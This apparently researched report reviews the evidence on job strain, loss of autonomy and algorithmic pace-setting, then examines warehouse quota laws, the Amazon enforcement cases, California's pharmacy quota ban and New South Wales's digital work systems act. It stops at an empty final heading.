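Autonomy at work means control over the order, method and speed of one's tasks, and over when to take breaks. A warehouse picker with a scanner loses most of it. The software assigns the next item, the workstation leaves few ways of picking it, and the target sets how many items to pick. The picker can pause, but has to make up the lost items later. On a slaughter line, a worker can't step away unless a colleague takes over. A radiologist with a target for delivering reports mainly loses control over speed, but still decides how to read the scan.

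### The demand-control model

In 1979 the American researcher Robert Karasek proposed that demanding work harms people mainly when they have little say in how to do it. Demands here mean workload and time pressure. Control means a say in decisions and the chance to use one's skills. The model sorts jobs into four types:

| | Low control | High control |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | High strain | Active |
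| Low demands | Passive | Low strain |

Karasek's model predicts the most illness in high-strain jobs. His examples of such jobs included machine-paced assembly, according to *Effects of short duration stress management training*. A software quota can push a job towards high strain by both adding time pressure and removing choice.

The strong form of the model also predicts that high demands and low control do more harm together than their separate effects would produce. Suppose high demands alone raise a risk by 10% and low control alone raises it by 20%. Together they would raise it by 32% (1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32) if they acted separately, and by more if Karasek is right. If the harm comes from the combination, an employer could make a fast pace much safer by giving workers more control.

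### Heart disease

Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026), in *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*, pooled 21 studies and found a 14% higher risk of heart disease in high-strain jobs (95% confidence interval 6% to 23%). In a Danish study of 1.66 million employees, *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, about 15 people in 10,000 developed heart disease each year. A 14% increase would mean about two more cases per 10,000 people each year.

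Most of the pooled studies relied on people's descriptions of their own jobs. People who are unhappy or already unwell may describe their jobs more negatively, which would create a link with illness even if the jobs did no harm. To avoid this, some researchers use a job-exposure matrix, which gives everyone in an occupation the same score. Studies with a matrix found a 6% higher risk, which could be due to chance, compared with 18% in studies based on self-reports.

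A matrix doesn't capture differences within an occupation, so two warehouse pickers get the same score even if only one has a quota. These studies therefore can't show what happens when an employer introduces pace-setting software into an existing job.

Three studies tested the strong form of Karasek's model, which holds that high demands and low control do extra harm in combination, and none found a significant effect. Low control by itself was associated with a 10% higher risk, and high demands with a 3% higher risk.

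The Danish study adds another reason for doubt. Employees whose jobs had just become high-strain had a 20% higher risk in the following year than those whose jobs had stayed free of strain, but so did employees whose strain had just ended. Perhaps changing jobs is itself stressful, or people leave hard jobs because they are already ill. Bonde and colleagues also note that the study's main result disappeared once the researchers adjusted for education. They conclude that the evidence for a causal link is limited and that any true effect is probably small.

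### Depression

The evidence is stronger for depression, but the size of the link depends heavily on the data. Madsen, Nyberg and colleagues (2017), in *Job strain as a risk factor for clinical depression*, combined published studies with unpublished data from 14 European cohorts:

| Data | People | Relative risk with job strain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six published studies | 27,461 | 1.77 | 1.47–2.13 |
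| Unpublished cohorts | 120,221 | 1.27 | 1.04–1.55 |
| Unpublished cohorts, adjusted for earlier symptoms | Not all cohorts | 1.03 | 0.81–1.32 |

Journals may have favoured striking results, which would explain some of the gap between the first two rows. The unpublished data also counted only depression treated in hospital, while some published studies used diagnostic interviews. The adjustment in the last row removes a bias if people with mild symptoms describe their jobs more negatively. But if their jobs had caused those symptoms before the study began, it removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

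Salonen, Falkstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European job exposure matrix (EuroJEM) for psychosocial exposures*, avoided self-reports by linking a job exposure matrix to the health records of nearly six million Finns, Norwegians and Swedes. They compared occupations in which at least half the workers have little say in decisions with occupations in which fewer than a quarter do. Depression was 50% more common among men in the first group than among men in the second. Among women, it was 28% more common in the first group.

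High demands seemed to matter much less than control. Compared with men in low-strain jobs, men in high-strain jobs had a 19% higher risk and men in passive jobs an 18% higher risk. Heavier demands therefore made almost no difference among men with little control. Men in active jobs, which combine high demands with high control, had a 21% lower risk. *Psychosocial working conditions and the risk of diagnosed depression*, based on Swedish registers, also suggests that control matters more than demands.

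If these links are causal, pace-setting software harms mental health more by taking decisions away than by adding work. But jobs with little control also tend to pay less, and Salonen and colleagues adjusted only for age and education. Adjusting for education lowered the relative risk for Finnish men from 1.67 to 1.36, and adjusting for income might lower it further. The researchers also suspect that their matrix measures demands poorly. "Decision authority" covers much more than speed, so a worker who loses control over speed alone may face a smaller risk.

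### Machine-paced work and electronic monitoring

Older studies looked at pace more directly. An American survey of 23 occupations, published in 1975, found that machine-paced assemblers were among the most bored, anxious and depressed workers. A few years later, Gunn Johansson and colleagues measured stress hormones in about two dozen workers at a Swedish sawmill. Those who worked at the machine's pace had more adrenaline in their urine than coworkers with freer jobs. Their adrenaline level also rose towards the end of the shift, while their coworkers' level fell.

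The paced jobs in the sawmill were also more repetitive, so pace may not explain the whole difference. Around 1980, Donald Broadbent and Dennis Gath tried to separate the effects of pace and repetition among British car workers. They found that repetitive work was associated with dissatisfaction and paced work with anxiety.

In a more recent experiment, *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, people assembled tiles with a robot. When the robot worked more slowly, participants felt less mental demand and time pressure. Giving them more autonomy had a broader effect on their perceived workload than slowing the robot down. A short laboratory task can't show the effects of years of such work, but the result fits the evidence on depression.

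Electronic monitoring differs from machine pacing because software can record how fast someone works without setting a target. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the main review, found that people had better attitudes to their work when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. The final version, published in 2022, pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found higher stress among monitored workers, whatever form the monitoring took, and no evidence that monitoring improved performance.

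*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), a second review from the same year, pooled 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance. These correlations are small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring and stress were unrelated.

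The two reviews draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both also average results from laboratory tasks with those from real jobs, and results from monitoring that carries no penalty with those from monitoring that can get someone dismissed. The average probably understates the stress of workers whose jobs depend on their monitored performance.

### How common algorithmic management is

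The most detailed figures from employers are in OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which summarises a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. These are the shares whose firms had at least one tool of each kind:

| Purpose of the software | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
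| Monitoring workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |

Surveys of workers give much lower figures. For Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, interviewers telephoned 70,316 people across the European Union in late 2024 and early 2025. Employees said whether software did the following automatically at their work:

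| What the software does | EU | Germany | Spain | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocates shifts or hours | 24% | 23% | 32% | 27% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% | 22% | 30% | 40% |
| Gives instructions to follow | 10% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Sets the speed of work | 5% | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Awards points or prizes | 13% | 12% | 21% | 10% |
| May cancel shifts after low scores | 7% | 3% | 16% | 5% |

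The surveys differ partly because they count different things. A firm with 1,000 employees counts as an adopter in the OECD survey even if its software affects only 50 of them. The OECD also includes programs that only log working time, which the European researchers treat separately as digital monitoring.

Five percent of the EU's roughly 200 million workers would be about ten million people, but more may work at an imposed pace. A picker who hurries to avoid a low rank might say that software ranks them but not that it sets their speed. Software that allocates tasks can also speed up work by leaving no gap between tasks.

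According to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), software that directs work is most common in transport and is also common in health care and manufacturing. Software that evaluates people is most common in finance, retail, hospitality and information technology.

### What managers and workers say

In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the software improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and freedom to decide. But nearly two thirds of those using it had at least one concern. About 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said the software did not adequately protect workers' physical or mental health. The survey did not include workers, so it can't show whether the people affected by the decisions also thought they were better.

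Among European employees, algorithmic management is only very weakly related to working conditions overall. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that software that directs work had a correlation of −0.04 with autonomy, accounting for less than 0.2% of its variation, and a correlation of 0.03 with stress.

The results differ when several systems operate together. About 2% of employees had software that tracked them physically, monitored their computer activity, directed their work and evaluated it. Their average stress was 0.21 standard deviations above the mean for all employees, and their average autonomy was 0.27 standard deviations below the mean. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical member of this group had more stress than about 58% of employees and less autonomy than about 60%. The 7% who had both physical tracking and automated direction, many of them in transport and logistics,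 also had worse conditions than average. The 9% whose software monitored their computer activity and scored their performance, mostly office workers, had average or slightly better conditions.

These comparisons are between different jobs, and tracked workers also had lower pay and more night shifts, which are stressful even without software. Employees who used no digital tools had less autonomy than average but the lowest stress of any group, so low autonomy does not always come with high stress.

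*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026) analyses the same survey by country. Reduced autonomy and more intense work appeared almost exclusively in Central and Eastern Europe, while Western countries generally showed no clear effect. The paper attributes this difference to labour market institutions. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite studies from Germany, where works councils have restricted digital monitoring and algorithmic management. This explanation is plausible, though East and West also differ in the kinds of work people do.

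Smaller surveys of more exposed groups report worse outcomes, even in the Nordic countries. FEPS's *Computer in command* covers over 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced some algorithmic management, and they reported less autonomy, more work and more stress. Union members in those sectors are not typical employees and may be more willing to criticise an employer.

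*An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* reports on 2,355 workers. Those who took more instructions from machines had less control over their jobs and more repetition, interruptions and information overload. They did not report significantly more physical stress or multitasking.

### AI tools in offices

Call centres have long been more like warehouses than other offices are. In the European survey, 15% of call-centre workers said a device set their speed, three times the overall share, although only 69 call-centre workers took part. AI assistants may instead lead people to work faster without any target.

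Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied this at an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed work on site two days a week from April to December 2025 and held about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

Ranganathan and Ye describe in *AI doesn’t reduce work* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) how employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without being asked. Many found the extra work rewarding. Willison, a programmer, quotes their account of people writing code by hand while an AI produced another version, or running several AI agents at once, in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* (2026). He finds the same boost in his own work exhausting.

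In Karasek's terms, these employees had active jobs, because the demands on them rose but they chose much of the extra work themselves. They may lose that choice if managers come to expect the higher output. The software company that told its engineers to double their output turned a similar gain into a target, but He and colleagues did not measure how its developers felt.

Ranganathan and Ye describe their research as still in progress. They studied one company in an industry where enthusiasm for AI is unusually high. They did not compare it with a similar company that didn't use AI, so workloads might have grown even without AI.

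A much larger experiment found nearly the opposite. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon and colleagues gave an AI assistant for email, meetings and documents to randomly chosen employees in a trial of 7,137 people at 66 firms. Those who used the assistant spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours, and the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of their tasks. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes the tool, but random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than observations at one company.

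Both results may be right. The assistant in the trial helped with routine office tasks and was far less capable than the coding agents of late 2025, which can take on whole projects. Managers also have less reason to raise everyone's workload when only some people in a firm have a tool. A better test would give newer agents to randomly chosen whole teams and measure hours, workload and stress for a year.

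### When software is the fairer boss

Software that sends each call to the worker who has waited longest spreads work more evenly than a supervisor who gives the easiest work to friends. A worker with a record of their output can also challenge a supervisor who calls them lazy. The OECD suggests that workers may benefit from more consistent and objective decisions. Managers in the United States commonly think the software reduces bias, while those in Europe and Japan are more likely to think it has no effect or increases bias. A program can also repeat the same unfairness every day, for example by giving one group of workers the heavier items.

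Frequent measurement can help people do better work. *The Invisible Eye?* describes a field study in which employees' call quality was higher when they were assessed more often. In an Indian garment factory, Ranganathan and Alan Benson found that workers with simple tasks became more productive when a device displayed their output, because they turned the work into a game against themselves. Workers with complex tasks became less productive, because the count left out much of what they did.

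In experiments by Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast, participants accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved than when a person was observing them, because they worried less about being judged and felt more autonomous. This difference would probably shrink if the software sent the results to a manager who could discipline workers.

### Designs that leave workers more control

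Workers mostly fare better with systems that give them information they can use than with systems that both direct their movements and track them. Transparent monitoring improves workers' attitudes but is not enough to prevent stress. Employers who want to reduce stress should also consider what the software decides and what happens to workers who fall behind.

One simple design choice that affects workers' control is the period over which the software averages their work. Suppose a picker with a target of 350 items an hour stops for five minutes. If the software averages each hour separately, the picker has to work 9% faster for the other 55 minutes. If it averages over a nine-hour shift, the picker only has to work 1% faster for the rest of the shift. The employer gets the same number of items, but the picker has far more control over when to rest.

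Workers can point out such problems if asked. In the OECD survey, managers at almost two thirds of firms said their firm had consulted workers or their representatives about the software. The OECD recommends consultation, but says researchers still need to measure how well it and other safeguards work.

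## Have laws on work quotas made the work safer?

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether these laws have made the work safer. At least five US states have passed laws on warehouse quotas since 2021, but these laws mainly require employers to disclose their quotas and leave time for breaks. None sets a maximum pace, so any effect on injuries is likely to be modest. Safety agencies have addressed pace more directly by citing Amazon for it. Washington State lost its main case, and the federal government settled.

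### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 701* (2021), known as AB 701, was the first US law on warehouse quotas. It took effect in January 2022 and covers employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse, or at least 1,000 at warehouses across the state. Agency workers and employees of companies under common control count towards these totals.

The warehouse must also belong to one of four industry groups: general warehousing, wholesale of durable goods, wholesale of non-durable goods, or online and mail-order retail. Courier services are not included, which could matter for the sites that Amazon reclassified as couriers in its injury reports, although the law applies to any establishment of a listed type, whatever the employer calls it.

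AB 701 defines a quota as a requirement to work at a specified speed, or to complete a specified amount of work, within a period no longer than one shift, if missing it can lead to discipline. Its main provisions are:

- The employer must give each new employee a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the possible penalties. Existing staff had to receive theirs within 30 days of the law taking effect.
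- No quota may prevent workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the bathroom (including a reasonable time to walk there) or obeying safety law.
- The employer may not discipline anyone for missing an undisclosed quota, or one that leaves no time for breaks or safety rules.
- Time spent complying with safety law counts as productive time. Meal and rest breaks do not, unless the worker has to stay on call.
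- Workers who believe a quota made them miss a break or break a safety rule can request a description of their quotas and their own speed data for the last 90 days. The employer has 21 days to respond. Former employees may make one such request.
- If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a complaint about quotas, or of their first data request in a calendar year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

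Workers can also sue for a court order that makes the employer comply, and can recover their legal costs if they win.

### Time for breaks, but no speed limit

The rule on breaks affects how much a person must do in a shift more than how fast they work between breaks. The picker with a target of 350 items an hour over nine working hours must handle 3,150 items. Two ten-minute trips to the restroom leave eight hours and 40 minutes. If the target isn't reduced for those trips, the picker has to handle 363 items an hour in the remaining time. If it is, the total falls to about 3,033 and the pace stays at 350. The picker gains some rest, but the employer could raise the target to 400 an hour and still comply with the rule on breaks.

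A quota that prevents workers from obeying safety law is also illegal, but California's safety law sets no maximum pace for warehouse work. A separate state rule on repetitive-motion injuries comes closest. If doctors diagnose such injuries in at least two people doing the same work within a year, the employer must evaluate the job and reduce the strain. The rule lists slower pacing among the measures to consider, but doesn't specify a pace.

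The provision on productive time could help someone who spends half a minute fetching a stepladder. But a scanner records only a gap between scans, so the employer needs some other way to credit that time. If workers have to explain each gap to a manager afterwards, many may still choose to work without the stepladder.

### Other states and Congress

New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws:

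| State | In force from | Employees at one site, or in the state | Main difference from California |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2022 | 100 or 1,000 | – |
| New York | June 2023 | 100 or 1,000 | Workers can also request co-workers' combined speed data |
| Minnesota | August 2023 | 250 or 1,000 | A high injury rate triggers a mandatory investigation |
| Washington | July 2024 | 100 or 1,000 | Quotas must include time to fetch tools and safety equipment |
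| Oregon | January 2025 | 100 or 1,000 | Little |

New York's provision on co-workers' data is particularly useful where an employer ranks people. A worker's own speed doesn't show whether they are close to the bottom, but they can compare it with the combined figures for people in the same job.

Minnesota's regulator must investigate a warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above its industry's average. In California, the threshold is 50% above the average, and the labor commissioner then decides whether to investigate. The two warehouses at the centre of the Amazon dispute had 6.3 and 8.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with 4.8 across California's warehouses (CalMatters, 2024). If the thresholds applied to these figures, both warehouses would exceed Minnesota's threshold of 6.2, but only one would exceed California's threshold of 7.2.

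A second New York law, in force since June 2025, requires large warehouse employers to have their jobs evaluated for the risk of musculoskeletal disorders and to reduce the risks they find. It deals with the hazard directly, but it also sets no numerical limit on pace. The Illinois legislature passed a quota bill in January 2025, but Governor JB Pritzker vetoed it.

KQED reported that a federal bill introduced in May 2024 would have extended protections like California's to the whole country. The bill would also have directed OSHA to write an ergonomics standard for warehouses, which the agency may need new authority to do because Congress repealed its earlier standard. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Supporters reintroduced it later that year, but it appears not to have become law.

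### Enforcement in California

The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report* covers the law's first year. By late December 2022 the office had received 168 reports of violations, many of which alleged more than one problem:

| Alleged problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| Quota prevents compliance with safety standards | 93 |
| Quota prevents bathroom use | 87 |
| Quota prevents meal breaks | 75 |
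| Employer did not describe the quota | 68 |

Only two people had complained of retaliation. That could mean employers rarely retaliated, or that few workers knew about the law or dared to use it. The office's explanation of workers' rights was also confusing, because it gave employers 30 days to supply speed data, under an older law on personnel records, although AB 701 allows only 21.

In autumn 2022 the office wrote to 1,105 warehouse employers and asked for their quotas. Only 361 replied. Investigators then visited 654 of the others and issued 550 requests for documents.

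The legislature had also asked for data on quotas at warehouses with above-average injury rates. These would have been the most useful figures for judging the law, but the office said they were "not yet available". AB 701 required only this one report, so the legislature would have to ask again to get them.

By June 2024 the commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, had cited four employers besides Amazon. The Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, reports fines of $318,000 for the food distributor Sysco and $1.3 million for the discount retailer Dollar General. García-Brower told CalMatters that many employers had complied, and estimated that about 4,900 workers would receive quota notices because of the investigations. This is evidence that enforcement changed what employers disclosed, but it does not show that anyone worked more slowly or got hurt less often.

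### Is a ranking a quota?

In May 2024 the commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers written notice of quotas at two warehouses east of Los Angeles. 404 Media, a technology news site, counts 46,697 violations at the Moreno Valley warehouse and 12,320 at the one in Redlands, each fined at $100. The violations involved nearly 3,000 workers over 20 weeks, which works out to about one violation per worker per week and about $2,000 in fines per worker.

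Amazon denies having fixed quotas. It says it assesses each person over a long period and against the whole site's performance, and that workers can look up their results at any time. García-Brower answers that the law was meant to prevent this kind of comparison between co-workers. In her view, hiding the target increases the pressure to hurry.

The dispute is over whether a ranking counts as a quota. Amazon could argue that a rank is not a "specified productivity speed", because nobody knows what speed will be enough until the co-workers' results are in. It could also argue that its weekly comparison falls outside the definition because it covers a period longer than a shift. But items per hour is still a speed, even if the employer averages it over a week. And if a ranking did not count as a quota, any warehouse could avoid the law by replacing its fixed target with a ranking.

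Workers' accounts support the commissioner. Carrie Stone, who worked at the Moreno Valley warehouse, says her manager gave her a written warning for missing the target by 1%, though she had not known what the target was that day, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Her manager could calculate a 1% shortfall only by comparing her output with a numerical target.

If the commissioner wins, much will depend on whether the notice states a number in advance or only a requirement to stay out of the slowest five percent. Workers could not tell from the second kind of notice how fast to work, and a rank-based target can rise during the period it covers. A number announced in advance would prevent both problems, though the employer could still set it too high.

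Disclosure may also let workers who are comfortably above the target slow down a little, while giving those below it a reason to hurry. Which effect is larger depends on where the employer sets the target and how many workers are near it.

Amazon appealed, and CalMatters expected the case to take years. Neither side appears to have announced an outcome by early December 2026.

### Washington's case against the pace itself

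Washington's Department of Labor and Industries challenged Amazon's pace of work without relying on a quota law. Like the federal government, the state requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and the department argued that the pace was such a hazard. It had no ergonomics rule to use because voters had repealed one in 2003.

The department issued Amazon four citations in 2021 and 2022, two for a warehouse in DuPont and one each for sites in Sumner and Kent. For each of the first three, it fined Amazon $7,000 and ordered the company to slow the work and remove ergonomic hazards, according to articles collected by the Strategic Organizing Center.

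For the Kent inspection, experts spent three days in December 2021 using video and electronic monitors to measure more than 50 people doing 12 tasks. They needed a court order because Amazon had refused to allow the monitors. About 40% of the workers they surveyed had felt pain in the previous week, and two thirds of those had taken medication for it. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Cited for Unsafe Work Practices at Washington Fulfillment Center* (2022) reports that inspectors judged 10 of the 12 tasks a serious hazard to workers' backs, shoulders, wrists or knees.

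The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries fined Amazon $60,000 for Kent and classed the violation as wilful because it had already warned the company in earlier citations. *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* lists possible remedies, including height-adjustable platforms, powered equipment for heavy pallets and a safe pace for each task. The department did not prescribe that pace, so Amazon would have had to work it out.

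Amazon appealed all four citations. It also sued in federal court, arguing that the state should not make it fix the alleged hazards before the appeal was over. The judge rejected this argument in March 2023, according to GlobeSt (2023), a property news site. He ruled only on the timing of the fixes, not on whether the pace was dangerous.

In July 2024 Stephen Pfeifer, a judge at the state board that hears such appeals, dismissed all four citations. The Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that he found Amazon's safety programme robust and the state's evidence "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs. In October the full board refused to review his decision, without giving a reason.

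Linking injuries to specific jobs is hard even if a hazard exists. Suppose a warehouse averages 60 injuries a year, spread evenly over 12 equally risky tasks. Each task averages five, but the chance that at least one will have ten or more in a given year by luck is nearly one in three. An agency can combine several years of records, but tasks and equipment change in the meantime. It therefore has to rely largely on measurements of strain and expert opinion about them, which an employer's own experts can dispute.

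The outcome did not settle whether a pace of work can be a recognised hazard. Amazon itself attributed the dismissal to a lack of evidence (Claims Journal, 2024), and another case with better evidence about particular jobs might succeed. The department said it would appeal to a superior court, which could decide the case again on the same record. No ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026.

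While the hearing was under way, the department also fined Amazon $85,800 over its Spokane warehouse, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. The department issued another citation over delivery drivers in Sumner. It found that the work left too little time for proper lifting, so drivers could not practically follow Amazon's own safety training, according to The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State. This somewhat different argument about pace may be easier to prove, because an inspector can time the lifting method Amazon teaches and compare it with the time the schedule allows. Amazon contested both citations.

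Since 2023, Washington law has again allowed the department to write ergonomics rules, but only for industries with unusually high rates of musculoskeletal claims, and no more than one rule a year. If it wrote a rule for warehouses, the department might not have to prove the hazard again at every site.

### The federal settlement

Similarly, the federal agency OSHA cited Amazon for ergonomic hazards in early 2023 after inspecting six warehouses in five states, and it later added other warehouses. OSHA relied on the general duty clause, which requires it to prove each hazard.

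OSHA and Amazon settled in December 2024. OSHA withdrew nine of its ten ergonomic citations, and Amazon accepted the tenth and paid $145,000. Amazon says it was already using certified ergonomists to check compliance at all its sites, consulting its employee safety committees and running mandatory ergonomics training, and that it agreed to continue. It regards the withdrawals as a sign that OSHA's case was weak.

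The settlement has a clear advantage over Washington's approach because it covers Amazon's warehouses across the country without OSHA having to win a case about each one. But none of these measures caps the pace of work or stops managers from disciplining the slowest workers. An ergonomist might recommend a slower pace for a particular job, but Amazon's managers have rejected such proposals from the company's own Soteria team.

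### California's ban on quotas for pharmacists

California has a much stricter law for chain pharmacies. Since January 2022, chains with at least 75 pharmacies in the state may not set quotas for work that requires a pharmacist's or pharmacy technician's licence. The ban covers targets for the number of prescriptions a person fills, the services they provide to patients and the revenue they bring in. Chains may still assess the quality of someone's work, or measure a pharmacy's revenue without attributing it to individuals.

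This law defines a quota as a fixed number or a formula that an employer uses to evaluate how many tasks someone performs. The word "formula" makes it harder to avoid the ban by ranking people, since a ranking is a calculation based on output. The chain breaks the law if it uses any quota, so an inspector doesn't have to decide whether a target leaves enough time for breaks or is too fast to be safe.

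A ban on quotas doesn't limit the workload. As in a warehouse, cutting staff raises the load on the remaining workers, even if none of them has a quota. A law that took effect in 2024 partly addresses this by giving the pharmacist in charge more authority over staffing. It also requires pharmacies to report medication errors to an independent organisation. Those reports began after the quota ban, so researchers cannot use them to tell how common errors were before it.

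A ban may also be easier to accept in pharmacies than in warehouses. Pharmacists have a licence to protect and a professional duty to check prescriptions, and a mistake can kill a customer. A warehouse employer would object that without individual targets it has no fair way to identify people who do little work. Under a ban, the employer could still measure output and talk to the slowest workers, as long as it did not discipline them for low output alone.

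### How to find out whether injuries fell

A fall in injuries in California after 2022 would not be enough to credit AB 701. Amazon's injury rate also fell across the country, including in states with no quota law. A fair test would compare the change in states that passed a law with the change elsewhere:

effect = (after − before, with a law) − (after − before, without a law)

Here is an invented example for large warehouses:

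| Injuries per 100 workers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a quota law | 6.0 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| State without one | 5.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |

The estimated effect is a fall of 0.3 injuries per 100 workers. This estimate is convincing only if the two states would have followed the same trend without the law. Researchers could check this by looking at several earlier years, and by making the same comparison for warehouses too small for the law to cover. If injuries in those small warehouses also fell by 0.3 more in the state with the law, something else probably caused the difference.

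Researchers could study the laws using the yearly injury summaries that OSHA already publishes for individual warehouses. The five state laws took effect at different times, which helps separate their effects from national trends. The pandemic makes 2020 a poor baseline. Researchers would also have to follow the same buildings over time, since a change of industry code could otherwise look like a change in injuries. With only five states to study, they could easily mistake the effect of a new injury programme at one large employer in California for an effect of the law.

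Better reporting could hide a real drop in injuries. Suppose employers recorded 70% of injuries before a quota law, and the law cut the true number by 10%. If workers also felt safer reporting injuries and the recorded share rose to 78%, the official rate would hardly change. Researchers should therefore also check hospital records and compensation claims, although these miss injured workers who don't seek treatment or file a claim.

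Injury rates alone would also not show why a law had worked or failed. If they stayed the same, employers might have ignored the law, or they might have disclosed their quotas and kept the same pace. Researchers need the quotas, along with records of how fast people worked before and after the law. California's commissioner can subpoena both when she receives a complaint. If she released them with workers' names removed, researchers could check whether AB 701 had slowed the pace of work.

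## What do laws on algorithmic management say about pace?

None of the main laws written for algorithmic management sets a maximum pace. The Australian state of New South Wales and the European Union instead require companies to assess whether their software endangers workers and to reduce the risks they find. Most of these rules have yet to take effect. The new duties in New South Wales are not yet in force, and only four EU countries met the December 2026 deadline to write the EU's platform rules into national law.

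### The New South Wales act

New South Wales passed its act on 12 February 2026, amending its general workplace safety law. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The software doesn't have to learn from data, so a spreadsheet that marks the slowest five percent of pickers would count, and an automated conveyor might too.

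The act spells out a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to keep workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable, without a fixed numerical limit. A business must ensure that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. A separate section applies the same duty to software that allocates work, and requires the business to consider whether the allocation creates any of these risks:

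- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

A target of 350 items an hour might be an excessive workload. A rule that counts restroom trips as idle time might be an unreasonable metric even if the workload is bearable. The act doesn't define "excessive" or "unreasonable", and it doesn't ban the four risks outright. An employer who considers the risks of a rank-based target and then keeps the target has met the duty to consider them, but could still be in breach of the duty to keep workers safe.

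Contractors have the same protection as employees. SafeWork NSW, the state's regulator, explains in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* that the general duty extends to workers whose activities a business influences or directs, so a courier doesn't have to prove that the app is an employer to be protected.

Couriers were one of the government's main reasons for the act. The NSW Government's *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age* mentions app workers penalised for taking breaks or refusing an unsafe route, and reports more than 366 incidents involving food delivery riders, seven of them fatal. It gives no period for these figures and doesn't link them to deadlines, so they show that the job is dangerous but don't establish that the apps are the cause.

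### Applying "reasonably practicable" to a pace

Under the state's safety law, what is reasonably practicable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what the business knows or ought to know about it, and whether suitable ways of reducing the harm exist. Cost is considered last, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose a warehouse has 100 pickers with a target of 350 items an hour. If it cut the target by 10%, to 315, it would need about 11 more pickers to keep the same output. At A$80,000 each, they would cost A$880,000 a year. If the slower pace prevented five injuries a year, that would be A$176,000 per injury prevented. The law gives no formula for weighing that cost, but a court might find it reasonable for shoulder injuries that end careers and grossly disproportionate for mild strains.

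Employers would find it much harder to refuse cheaper changes. It costs almost nothing to average a picker's rate over the whole shift instead of each hour, or to credit the time spent fetching a stepladder. A duty of care is therefore likely to change how employers measure and enforce a target before it changes the target itself.

What the employer knows also matters. A company with an internal study like Amazon's Project Soteria could hardly claim it did not know that pace might injure people. This could discourage companies from doing such studies, but the law also covers what a business ought to know, and anyone can read the published research on repetitive work.

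A business can break this law by exposing workers to a risk, even if no one gets hurt. Inspectors can order improvements without going to court. But to convict a business, a prosecutor has to prove both the risk and a practicable way of reducing it. Washington State's case against Amazon failed over similar evidence about particular jobs. For the most serious breaches, L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, puts the maximum penalty at about A$2.3 million, ten years in prison or both.

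### Union officials' access to the software

Union officials with a safety entry permit will be able to require a business to help them access and inspect a digital work system if they suspect a breach of safety law. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. When the minister, Sophie Cotsis, introduced the bill in 2025, she gave code, performance metrics and data logs as examples of what they could inspect, according to HSF Kramer's *Further WHS reforms*.

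With the logs, an official could check whether a picker's target rose whenever colleagues were absent, or how many warnings followed restroom trips. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* notes that permit holders already have the right to inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach. The act also requires the employer to help them, because without help they may be able to see very little of the system.

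### What is in force in New South Wales

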